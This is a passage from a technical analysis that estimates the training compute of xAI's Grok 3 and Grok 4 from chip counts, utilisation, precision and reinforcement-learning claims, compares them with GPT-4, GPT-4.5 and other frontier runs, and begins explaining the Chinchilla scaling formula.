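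Number precision could make as large a difference. Chips can run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and at that speed the same chips could reach Epoch AI's total in three months with ordinary utilisation. There is almost no evidence about which precision xAI used. *AI progress is about to speed up* mentions 8-bit numbers as a possibility for the new generation of models, but xAI has not said. If it did use them, Grok 3 is harder to compare with GPT-4, because Epoch AI counts each operation as one FLOP whatever its precision. A run with 8-bit numbers can therefore have twice the FLOP of a 16-bit run without doing twice as much useful work.

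The later chips are the least convincing explanation for the gap, because they would have added 1e26 FLOP only if all of them had worked normally from the start of December.

Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model, in a separate column, so its 4.6e26 should be mostly pretraining. But the list doesn't show whether that figure includes any of the reinforcement learning from January and February. If it does, some of the difference between the two estimates doesn't come from pretraining.

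### Grok 2 as a baseline

Any estimate that starts from "ten times Grok 2" depends on the figure for Grok 2, and public statements disagree on how many H100s that model used. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100* quotes Musk's figure of around 20,000, from an audio chat on X. Fortune (2024) put the number at around 15,000, and the figure given in the Grok 3 livestream was fewer than 8,000.

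If Grok 2 trained for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, it would have used 2.5e25 FLOP on 8,000 chips, 4.7e25 on 15,000, or 6.2e25 on 20,000. Ten times these amounts would be 2.5e26 to 6.2e26 FLOP, a wider range than the published estimates for Grok 3 span.

Colossus limits which of these combinations are possible. Fifteen times the largest Grok 2 figure would be 9.3e26 FLOP, which would need 86 percent utilisation for the full 125 days, and no large run achieves that. Even ten times the Grok 2 figure would need 58 percent. So if Grok 2 used 20,000 chips for three months, xAI exaggerated the multiple. More likely, the chip counts refer to different things, such as all the chips available to xAI and the chips used at the same time in one run.

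Epoch AI's baseline figure of 3.0e25 FLOP is closest to the account with the fewest chips. At 40 percent utilisation, 8,000 H100s would need 109 days to do that much computation, 15,000 would need 58 days, and 20,000 would need 43 days. All three run lengths are plausible, so the chip counts can't confirm or refute the baseline.

### Parameters don't settle it

Compute can also be estimated by multiplying parameters by training tokens, which would avoid these questions about hardware. But according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI had not disclosed the parameter count or the training data when Grok 3 launched.

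In November 2025 Musk told the investor Ron Baron that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Other published figures are 1.7 trillion and 2.7 trillion. Musk's figure is preferable because he runs xAI, though he was speaking in round numbers to promote the next model, Grok 5, which he said would have 6 trillion.

The formula uses active parameters, but he gave only the total. If Grok 3 had the same active share as GPT-4 according to the leak (280 billion out of 1.8 trillion), about 470 billion of its parameters would be active. Then 3e26 FLOP would be enough to train on 107 trillion tokens, and 4.6e26 FLOP on 164 trillion. Both are far more than the 13 trillion reported for GPT-4. If half of Grok 3's parameters were active, the same amounts of compute would be enough for only 33 trillion and 51 trillion tokens.

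The parameter count is compatible with either estimate because the share of parameters active for each token and the number of training tokens are unknown. If xAI released the model's weights, as it did with Grok 1, researchers could read the active share from the files. The parameter count would then be a useful check, though the number of training tokens would still be unknown.

### Between 14 and 22 times GPT-4

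The two published figures for Grok 3 are about 14 and 22 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The lower figure is better supported, because it follows from ordinary assumptions about the cluster and from the "10X" in Musk's post. The higher figure, 4.6e26 FLOP, requires a longer or more efficient run, or 8-bit numbers, and nobody has shown that xAI had any of these. But the evidence against the higher figure isn't strong enough to reject it.

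The multiple also depends on the figure for GPT-4's compute, which comes from a leak. Hotz's figure of 3e25 FLOP would reduce the lower multiple to 10, and the low end of the leaked ranges, 1.95e25 FLOP, would raise the higher one to 24. "About 20 times" GPT-4's compute is therefore a convenient choice from a range of 10 to 24.

The order of magnitude is much more certain. Grok 3 is the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP. The true figure could be lower only if xAI used its 100,000 chips for less than 39 days at 30 percent utilisation. That is hard to believe, because xAI built the cluster in a hurry specifically to train this model and had most of the autumn to use it.

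The remaining uncertainty about Grok 3's compute creates a proportionally smaller uncertainty in estimates of returns to scale. Researchers usually compare capability with the number of times compute has doubled, because each further improvement tends to require multiplying compute again. Fourteen times GPT-4's compute is 3.8 doublings, and 22 times is 4.5. If Grok 3's advantage over GPT-4 came entirely from compute, choosing the wrong end of this range would change the estimated gain per doubling by about 16 percent.

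## How much reinforcement learning Grok 4 received

The main unknowns for Grok 3 are the length and efficiency of one pretraining run. For Grok 4, another is the amount of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which xAI says it greatly expanded. In its announcement, xAI said it ran this stage "at pretraining scale" on 200,000 GPUs, that new infrastructure and algorithms "increased the compute efficiency of our training by 6x", and that the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". The company didn't say what it was counting or what it was comparing with. Depending on how these statements are read, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used between 6e25 and 3e26 FLOP, and its total training compute was either slightly higher than Grok 3's or nearly double.

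### The slide and the speeches

xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream on July 9, 2025. The opening slide showed the model's pretraining and reinforcement learning as bars of about equal size, without numbers or units. It also gave Grok 3 and Grok 4 the same amount of pretraining. The literal meaning is that xAI put as much into reinforcement learning as into pretraining, but equal bars could stand for equal FLOP, equal chip time or equal cost.

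Musk claimed far more, saying that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, which made "one hundred times more training" than Grok 2, according to an automatic transcript of the livestream, *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). A hundred times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 is 3e27 FLOP. If 100,000 H100s had run continuously from September 2, 2024 and 200,000 from February 17, 2025, they would have done 3.9e27 FLOP at their 16-bit peak by the day Grok 4 came out. Musk's total would therefore need 77 percent utilisation for ten months. Using 8-bit numbers would halve that requirement, but most of the work would have been reinforcement learning, which runs far less efficiently than pretraining.

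The xAI researcher Tony Wu then explained the hundredfold figure. He said there are two types of training compute, and that the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 was in pretraining, while the step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 was in reasoning and reinforcement learning. But a tenfold increase in one type followed by a tenfold increase in the other doesn't increase their total a hundredfold. If, for example, Grok 3 had 10 units of pretraining and 1 of reinforcement learning, and Grok 4 had 10 of each, the total would have risen from 11 to 20.

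The tenfold claim also has several versions. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more compute in reinforcement learning than any rival model. The Information understood xAI to mean ten times the reinforcement learning of Grok 3. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applied the multiple to all of the previous version's training. That would bring the total back to about 3e27 FLOP and fail for the same reason as Musk's claim. The Information's version is the most credible because xAI knew how much reinforcement learning both of its own models had received, while Ba could only have guessed what OpenAI or Google had used.

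The sixfold efficiency gain is also unclear. It could mean that each chip did more useful arithmetic per hour, that the model learned more from the same arithmetic, or both. If xAI had already counted this gain in its tenfold increase, the actual arithmetic would have grown only about 1.7 times. But the announcement lists the two figures separately, which suggests that the tenfold increase is in compute alone.

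### One step of reinforcement learning

Chip time and FLOP diverge much more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because of how each training step works. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a common method, group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. xAI has not said which method it used, but the alternatives follow the same basic cycle of generating answers, checking them and updating the model.

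In this method, the model makes from a handful to hundreds of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. The score may depend on things like formatting as well as the answer.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets 4 right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. The update makes the 4 attempts above the average more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 had been right, or all 16 wrong, no attempt would have differed from the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem, even though generating the attempts would have taken as much compute.

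Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training its Qwen model, after filtering for the hardest problems the model could still solve. Wu also said in the livestream that fewer problems are hard enough as the model improves. xAI needed new problems as well as chips to train for ten times as long, which is presumably why it collected checkable problems from so many more fields.

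When a developer publishes the details, the compute is easy to calculate. Epoch AI did this for Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, using an estimate of 10,000 tokens for the average attempt:

- 90 steps × 64 problems × 8 attempts = 46,080 attempts
- 46,080 × 10,000 tokens = 460 million tokens
- 460 million × 14 billion × 6 FLOP = 4e19 FLOP

Generating each token takes another 2 FLOP per parameter, which brings this figure to 5e19. xAI has published only one of the numbers in this calculation for Grok 4, an approximate total parameter count that came from Musk.

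### Why generating text wastes chip time

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it to process thousands of tokens together. In a rollout, the model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it, so the chip has to fetch the active parameters again for every token.

Fetching parameters from memory is slow compared with arithmetic. An H100 reads about 3.35e12 bytes per second from its memory. A 16-bit parameter occupies 2 bytes and is used in about 2 FLOP per token, so a chip working on a single rollout can do only about 3.35e12 FLOP per second, a third of one percent of its peak.

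The remedy is to generate many rollouts in parallel, so that the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. About 300 at a time would be enough in principle. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for all the text generated so far in each rollout, and with long chains of reasoning these results fill the memory well before there are 300 rollouts. The problem is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, because each expert handles only some of the rollouts.

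Chips also sit idle because some attempts run much longer than others, and a step can't finish until the slow ones are done or abandoned. Patel and AJ add that most of the environments in which models practise, such as a browser or a system for running code, run on separate servers without GPUs, and every exchange with them causes a delay. xAI trained Grok 4 to use a code interpreter and a web browser, so it must have had these delays too.

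Estimates of how much efficiency is lost in reinforcement learning vary widely. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Comparing the geometric means of these ranges, reinforcement learning is less efficient by a factor of 2.3 or 7. A factor of three to five, between these two, is a reasonable working assumption for Grok 4. The model's prices also suggest that generating text is less efficient. xAI charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, although reading and writing a token take about the same arithmetic. But companies also set prices by what customers will pay.

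The factor could also be smaller, because reinforcement learning includes updating the model on finished rollouts, which resembles pretraining and is about as efficient. If xAI generated at 8 percent utilisation, updated at 40 percent and trained on every rollout, average utilisation would be 20 percent, half that of pretraining. For the average to fall to a third or a fifth of pretraining's, xAI would have had to discard many rollouts, generate even more slowly or lose a lot of time waiting.

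### Three readings of "pretraining scale"

All three readings depend on an estimate of pretraining compute. The better-supported estimate for Grok 3 is 3e26 FLOP, and the slide showed the same amount for Grok 4.

If the bars stood for FLOP, reinforcement learning added another 3e26 and the total was 6e26.

If they stood for GPU-hours, the chips spent the same time on both stages but did only a third to a fifth as much arithmetic during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would then have taken 0.6e26 to 1e26 FLOP, for a total of 3.6e26 to 4e26. GPU-hours are the more natural unit for a company that buys chips and divides their time between projects.

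If reinforcement learning compute rose tenfold and ended up equal to pretraining compute, it must have been about 10 percent of pretraining compute for Grok 3. Total training compute would then have grown from 3.3e26 to 6e26 FLOP, or 1.8 times. The total would have grown much less than tenfold because reinforcement learning had been the smaller part of training.

The table combines these readings with the two published figures for Grok 3's pretraining. The last column assumes that Grok 3 had a tenth as much reinforcement learning as Grok 4.

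| What was equal | Total with 3e26 of pretraining | Total with 4.6e26 of pretraining | Growth over Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6e26 | 9.2e26 | 1.8 times |
| GPU-hours, at a third of the utilisation | 4e26 | 6.1e26 | 1.3 times |
| GPU-hours, at a fifth of the utilisation | 3.6e26 | 5.5e26 | 1.2 times |

The cluster's capacity helps to choose between them. The 3e26 figure assumes three months on 100,000 chips, or 216 million GPU-hours. In the 142 days between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4, 200,000 chips could have supplied 682 million. Spending another 216 million on reinforcement learning would have taken the whole cluster 45 days, leaving 97 days for other work.

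Matching pretraining's FLOP would have been much harder. At a third of pretraining's utilisation, it would have taken 648 million GPU-hours, or 135 of the 142 days. At a fifth, it would have taken 225 days. xAI could have started before Grok 3's launch, and the GB200s may have helped at the end, but xAI also needed Colossus for other work. Musk said in the livestream that Grok 4 used version 6 of the company's foundation model and that version 7 was already in training. If version 6 was a new pretraining run rather than an update of Grok 3's base, it used chips from the same supply.

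Reinforcement learning could still have used as many FLOP as pretraining if it reached half of pretraining's utilisation, since 90 days on the full cluster would then be enough. The sixfold efficiency gain might have allowed this if it came mainly from xAI using its chips better. Without evidence that it did, equal GPU-hours is the better reading, because it fits the slide and doesn't require unusual efficiency.

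### Epoch AI's total

Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP. The same figure appears in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about when a training run will reach 1e27 FLOP, but RAND credits Epoch AI, so it isn't a second estimate.

Epoch AI has also estimated what the training consumed, starting from 246 million H100-hours. Its calculation for electricity resembles the one for the cluster's peak power:

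- 246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 172 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for the chips
- 172 GWh × 2.03 = 350 GWh with the other hardware
- 350 GWh × 1.2 = 420 GWh with cooling and power conversion
- 420 GWh × 0.75 = 315 GWh, because average power during training is about three quarters of the peak

Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million, based on renting the chips at about $2 an hour. Adding up electricity and the chips' loss of value over the run gives the same cost. The match is some evidence about rental prices, but it doesn't confirm the size of the run because both methods assume the same amount of chip use. If xAI spent 216 million chip-hours on each stage, the same method would give about 540 GWh and $860 million.

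The total of 5e26 FLOP is hard to reconcile with the slide. Epoch AI's list of large models has Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP. If Grok 4 had that much pretraining, only 0.4e26 FLOP is left for reinforcement learning, about 9 percent of the pretraining. If reinforcement learning had used as much FLOP as pretraining, the total would have been 9.2e26. Even with equal GPU-hours at a fifth of the utilisation, it would have been 5.5e26.

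Epoch AI doesn't say in its summary of its method how much it scaled up the Grok 3 figures. It could have reached its published total by assuming that reinforcement learning grew from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent, since adding 10 percent to 4.6e26 gives 5.1e26. That assumption would fit the claim of a tenfold increase but leave out the one about pretraining scale. This is only a guess at Epoch AI's reasoning, but 1 percent would have been a reasonable starting point, because Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that most language models had until recently used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it.

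Starting from the lower figure for Grok 3 doesn't solve the problem, because the GPU-hours don't fit. If pretraining took 3e26 of the 5e26 FLOP, reinforcement learning would have taken 2e26, or two thirds as much as pretraining. At 40 percent utilisation, that pretraining would use 208 million of the 246 million GPU-hours. The remaining 38 million hours could supply at most 1.4e26 FLOP, even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers, the chips would still have to average 73 percent of their peak speed to reach 2e26, and rollouts run at far below that.

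Splitting the 246 million hours equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning doesn't work at 16-bit precision either. Pretraining would get 123 million hours and would need 68 percent utilisation to reach 3e26 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, it would need 34 percent, which is ordinary. So Epoch AI's hours are compatible with the slide only if xAI pretrained largely in 8-bit arithmetic, and xAI has never said that it did.

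Epoch AI warns that its estimates of FLOP and GPU-hours for Grok 4 depend largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". Its total is still a useful rough estimate for the whole run, because it falls between the 3.6e26 and 6e26 that the readings give with the lower pretraining figure. But subtracting the Grok 3 total from it is not a reliable way to find the share of reinforcement learning, because a small error in either total would greatly change the difference. If the true figure for Grok 3 were 10 percent lower than Epoch AI's estimate, the amount left for reinforcement learning would double.

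### How unusual the claim was

In May 2025, two months before Grok 4, Epoch AI collected what outsiders knew about the reinforcement learning of reasoning models. Among the models it could estimate, DeepSeek-R1 used the most compute for reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, at roughly 20 percent. Its reinforcement learning took about 6e23 FLOP and generated some 2 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train its base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning the share was less than 0.01 percent. These two are poor guides to the leading models, because Nvidia and Microsoft first trained them on answers written by other companies' reasoning models and so needed less reinforcement learning.

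216 million GPU-hours would be about 1,500 times what Nvidia used. As late as June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that laboratories spent little on reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, and asked what prevented it from catching up. A month later, xAI claimed that its reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining.

Epoch AI had expected this to happen a little later. OpenAI had shown a chart in which its reasoning model o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI took this to mean reinforcement learning compute. If that compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from about the level of DeepSeek-R1, it would match the largest training runs by 2026. Starting from R1's 6e23 FLOP in January 2025, that rate gives 1e25 to 6e25 FLOP by July. Grok 4 is at the top of this range if its reinforcement learning used as many GPU-hours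 as its pretraining at a fifth of the utilisation, and at five times the top if the two used equal FLOP.

Ba's comparison with rivals gives a similar number. If o1 used about as much reinforcement learning as R1, which scored similarly, then o3 used about 6e24 FLOP, and ten times that is 6e25. This calculation is weak because o1 was probably larger than R1 and would have needed more compute for the same number of tokens. But it shows that Ba could have been right about rivals even if Grok 4 was far from equal FLOP.

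A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute much more once reinforcement learning is as large as pretraining. Going from 10 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent multiplies the total by 1.8, but another tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in reinforcement learning compute to slow to the pace of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. In September 2025 it repeated that the faster rate couldn't last much more than a year.

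Newer spending figures from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai don't show whether they followed xAI, because the totals don't separate reinforcement learning from pretraining. Both companies disclosed their spending on compute for research and development when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 23 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

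## What the two models say about the growth of training compute

The compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 can be used to calculate how fast the largest training runs grew after GPT-4:

growth per year = (later model's compute ÷ earlier model's compute)^(1 ÷ years between them)

There were 706 days (1.93 years) between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and xAI's presentation of Grok 3. The lower estimate of Grok 3's training compute is 14.3 times GPT-4's, which implies growth by a factor of 4.0 per year (14.3^(1/1.93)). The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates. All the calculations use 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4.

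| Model and estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, three months on 100,000 chips | 3e26 | 14 | 4.0 |
| Grok 3, Epoch AI's list | 4.6e26 | 22 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4, equal GPU-hours for both stages | 3.6e26 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's total | 5e26 | 24 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4, equal FLOP for both stages | 6e26 | 29 | 4.2 |

According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Grok 3 fits that trend, and Grok 4 is near or below its lower edge. At 5 times a year, compute should have grown 1.9 times in the 142 days between the two launches. The estimates show that much growth only when the highest one for Grok 4 is compared with the lower one for Grok 3, which is half as large.

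The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Grok 3 is in Epoch AI's data. There are also few solid figures for the period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the data on the largest recent runs are mostly uncertain, informal estimates, and gives Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in 2022 to 2024 as 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. Measuring growth between release dates adds another error. If OpenAI waited six months longer after training to release GPT-4 than xAI did to release Grok 3, the true rate up to Grok 3 was only 3.0 to 3.6 times a year.

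Nearly all of the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 3 came from hardware. Colossus had four times as many chips as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, and each was 3.2 times as fast, making the combined speed 12.7 times as high. The lower Grok 3 estimate is based on a run about as long as GPT-4's, and slightly better utilisation accounts for the rest of the increase.

Over the long run, training compute has grown through longer runs as well as larger systems. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest training systems grow about 12 times every two years, or 3.5 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of 4.9 times a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's trend. But Epoch AI considers runs longer than about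 nine months uneconomic and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, growth would fall towards 3.5 times a year unless developers built clusters faster or trained across several of them.

### One company's largest run

A line from GPT-4 to Grok 3 joins the largest known runs of two companies, so its slope doesn't reflect how much other developers scaled. Many of them scaled very little. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times its compute. Even tripling in two and a half years is growth of only about 1.6 times a year. Over the same period, the compute used by the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year. The two rates can differ this much because the models with the most compute often weren't the best ones.

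*AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that the median training compute of notable models also grew slowly, by a factor of only 1.35 from 2024 to 2025. But the same calculation gives a 48-fold rise from 2023 to 2024, so the median probably depends a lot on which models are in the dataset.

In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Claude Opus 4 is second to Grok 3 and is the largest run by any company other than xAI, at 1.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI calls this figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5e25 and 2e26. It had no hardware data, so it reasoned from the model's likely size compared with earlier Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in the same month as Grok 3, is third at 6.4e25. If that figure is right, the compute used for OpenAI's largest run grew by a factor of only 1.8 a year after GPT-4.

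### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI inferred the 6.4e25 figure from benchmark scores, as it did for many other models from secretive developers. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores, which flattens as scores approach the maximum. It then takes the median of the resulting compute estimates. Newer training methods achieve higher scores with the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on test-time compute.

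Epoch AI tested the method by removing one known model at a time, refitting the curves and estimating that model's compute. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, against a true value of 3.8e25, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24, more than four times too high. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For a model released two years after GPT-4, a 2.2-fold error changes the yearly growth rate by a factor of 1.5, so OpenAI's estimated growth of 1.8 times a year could easily be 1.2 or 2.7.

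Evidence about the hardware suggests that even 2.7 is too low. For a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The size of the cluster came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, these ranges give:

- 40,000 chips for 90 days: 1.2e26 FLOP
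- 63,000 chips for 122 days, the middle of both ranges on a ratio scale: 2.7e26 FLOP
- 100,000 chips for 165 days: 5.7e26 FLOP

The lowest of these is almost twice the listed figure, and the middle one is four times as high. The figure would be as low as 6.4e25 FLOP only if OpenAI had used the smallest cluster for the shortest time at 21 percent utilisation. The hardware estimate is better, and Epoch AI itself says it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP.

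The score-based method probably failed here because GPT-4.5 did worse on tests than expected for its compute. A model that uses compute inefficiently can get the same score as a smaller, more efficient one, and the curve then gives the same compute estimate for both. GPT-4.5 was also larger than any model in the published check.

If GPT-4.5 used 2.7e26 FLOP, OpenAI's training compute grew by a factor of 3.7 a year after GPT-4, rather than 1.8, and GPT-4.5 comes close to the lower estimate for Grok 3. xAI may then have been less exceptional than the list suggests. Its run was the best-documented large run of early 2025, but may have been the largest by only a small margin.

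### Why GPT-5 probably used less

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch's comparison doesn't include a FLOP total for GPT-5, so the upper limit on its compute is as uncertain as GPT-4.5's compute. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-5 could still have used several times as much compute as GPT-4.

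Epoch AI's explanation starts with the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024. It roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on later training. A company that could improve its models so cheaply had little reason to pay for a larger pretraining run first.

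OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or trained a smaller model with them until total training compute was just as large. Epoch AI's explanation is that either would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning at a new scale needs experiments and carefully prepared tasks, and both take longer with a bigger model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So it did as much as it could with a smaller model and released that.

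Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5. If a large model wrote some of a smaller model's training data, it is also debatable whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller model's total.

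### Stalled, redirected or delayed

People who follow these figures disagree about what happened to training compute after GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces the claim that scaling was dead to headlines in autumn 2024, when companies were reportedly no longer getting enough in return for larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5 then disappointed many users, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 seemed to confirm that scaling was dead. That claim is mostly about returns, though, and companies can keep buying compute while returns fall. As a claim about compute, it conflicts with Grok 3 and with the hardware evidence on GPT-4.5. If the largest runs did stop growing, they stopped after February 2025.

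Another view is that growth moved to areas that the usual measure captures poorly. For Grok 4, xAI spent its additional compute on reinforcement learning. Experiments are a larger example. Based on Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and rental prices, GPT-4.5's final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. (The spending figures come from documents for investors and include a projection for the last quarter.) Most of that money went to work that estimates of final training compute don't include. However, reinforcement learning compute couldn't keep growing at its 2025 pace for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said early that year that they could sustain the pace for only one or two years.

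You's own explanation is a shortage of chips. He estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP needs at least 200,000. With H100s at 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 chips would take 145 days. OpenAI would have had to divert them from its users and its experiments, which You told Transformer would be "pretty irresponsible". He also considers it unrealistic to multiply compute by 100 every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible. That is 4.6 times a year, close to the long-run trend.

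The shortage is the best explanation for Grok 3. xAI kept pace with the trend because it was the first to put 100,000 H100s in one building and had fewer users to serve than OpenAI. The shortage also made reinforcement learning attractive to the other labs, because it could improve models without a larger cluster, so this explanation complements the previous one.

If developers were waiting for clusters, larger models should have appeared once the clusters were ready. A contributor to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another forum discussion, thinks this happened in late 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and estimates that each used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's training compute. This is an informed guess, since neither company has published a figure. Even at 25 times, training compute would have grown only 3.3 times a year since GPT-4.

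### Models above 1e26 FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 models in all, including Grok 3, would exceed 1e26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6 times a year and that smaller runs would be distributed below it much as they had been since 2010. For 2027 alone, the projection ranges from about 10 models in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. Because these projections assume that the trend continues, they can't be used as evidence that it did.

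Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so Grok 4 adds nothing to the count if xAI built it on Grok 3's pretraining. The projection covers only publicly known models with a compute estimate, and by 2026 the leading developers were disclosing very little that outsiders could use to make one. In a summary of its research, Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

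Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that training it took about 1e27 FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* contains a similar calculation, which assumes that a developer gave one run 300 megawatts of chips, equivalent to 200,000 H100s, for three months. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, that comes to 1.3e27 FLOP.

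Either figure would put growth since GPT-4 at 3.5 to 3.8 times a year. But the 1.3e27 figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would have done about 6e26 FLOP, only twice the lower estimate for Grok 3. The calculation also uses no information about how Anthropic trained Mythos, so it shows only what a company of that size could have done. Grok 4 is the latest model with a public estimate tied to a particular training run.

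Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain why Mythos was so much better than earlier models. Later evidence counts somewhat against this. According to a summary by Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, the independent evaluator METR reported in November 2026, after seeing internal data, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the report doesn't help outsiders estimate any one model's compute.

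xAI's parent company now has enough chips for a much larger training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, puts the second Colossus site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 15 times the hardware behind Grok 3's pretraining. Training on the whole site for three months at 40 percent utilisation would use 4.7e27 FLOP. Training compute growing fivefold a year from the lower Grok 3 estimate would have reached the same level in November. The company hasn't said whether it has used the site for a single run of that size.

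## What Grok 3's test results show about larger pretraining

xAI released Grok 2 and Grok 3 six months apart and says it used 10 to 15 times more compute for Grok 3. Few public pairs of models are better suited to showing the effect of larger pretraining. Their results can also be compared with a prediction from experiments on much smaller models.

### What the scaling formula predicts

The prediction concerns a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. At each step, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

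Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

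Compute enters through the approximation C = 6ND. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split of a budget between size and data, and the last step below puts that split back into the loss:

- Replace D with C/(6N), so that for a fixed budget the loss depends only on N.
- Find the N with the lowest loss by setting the derivative to zero, which gives α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
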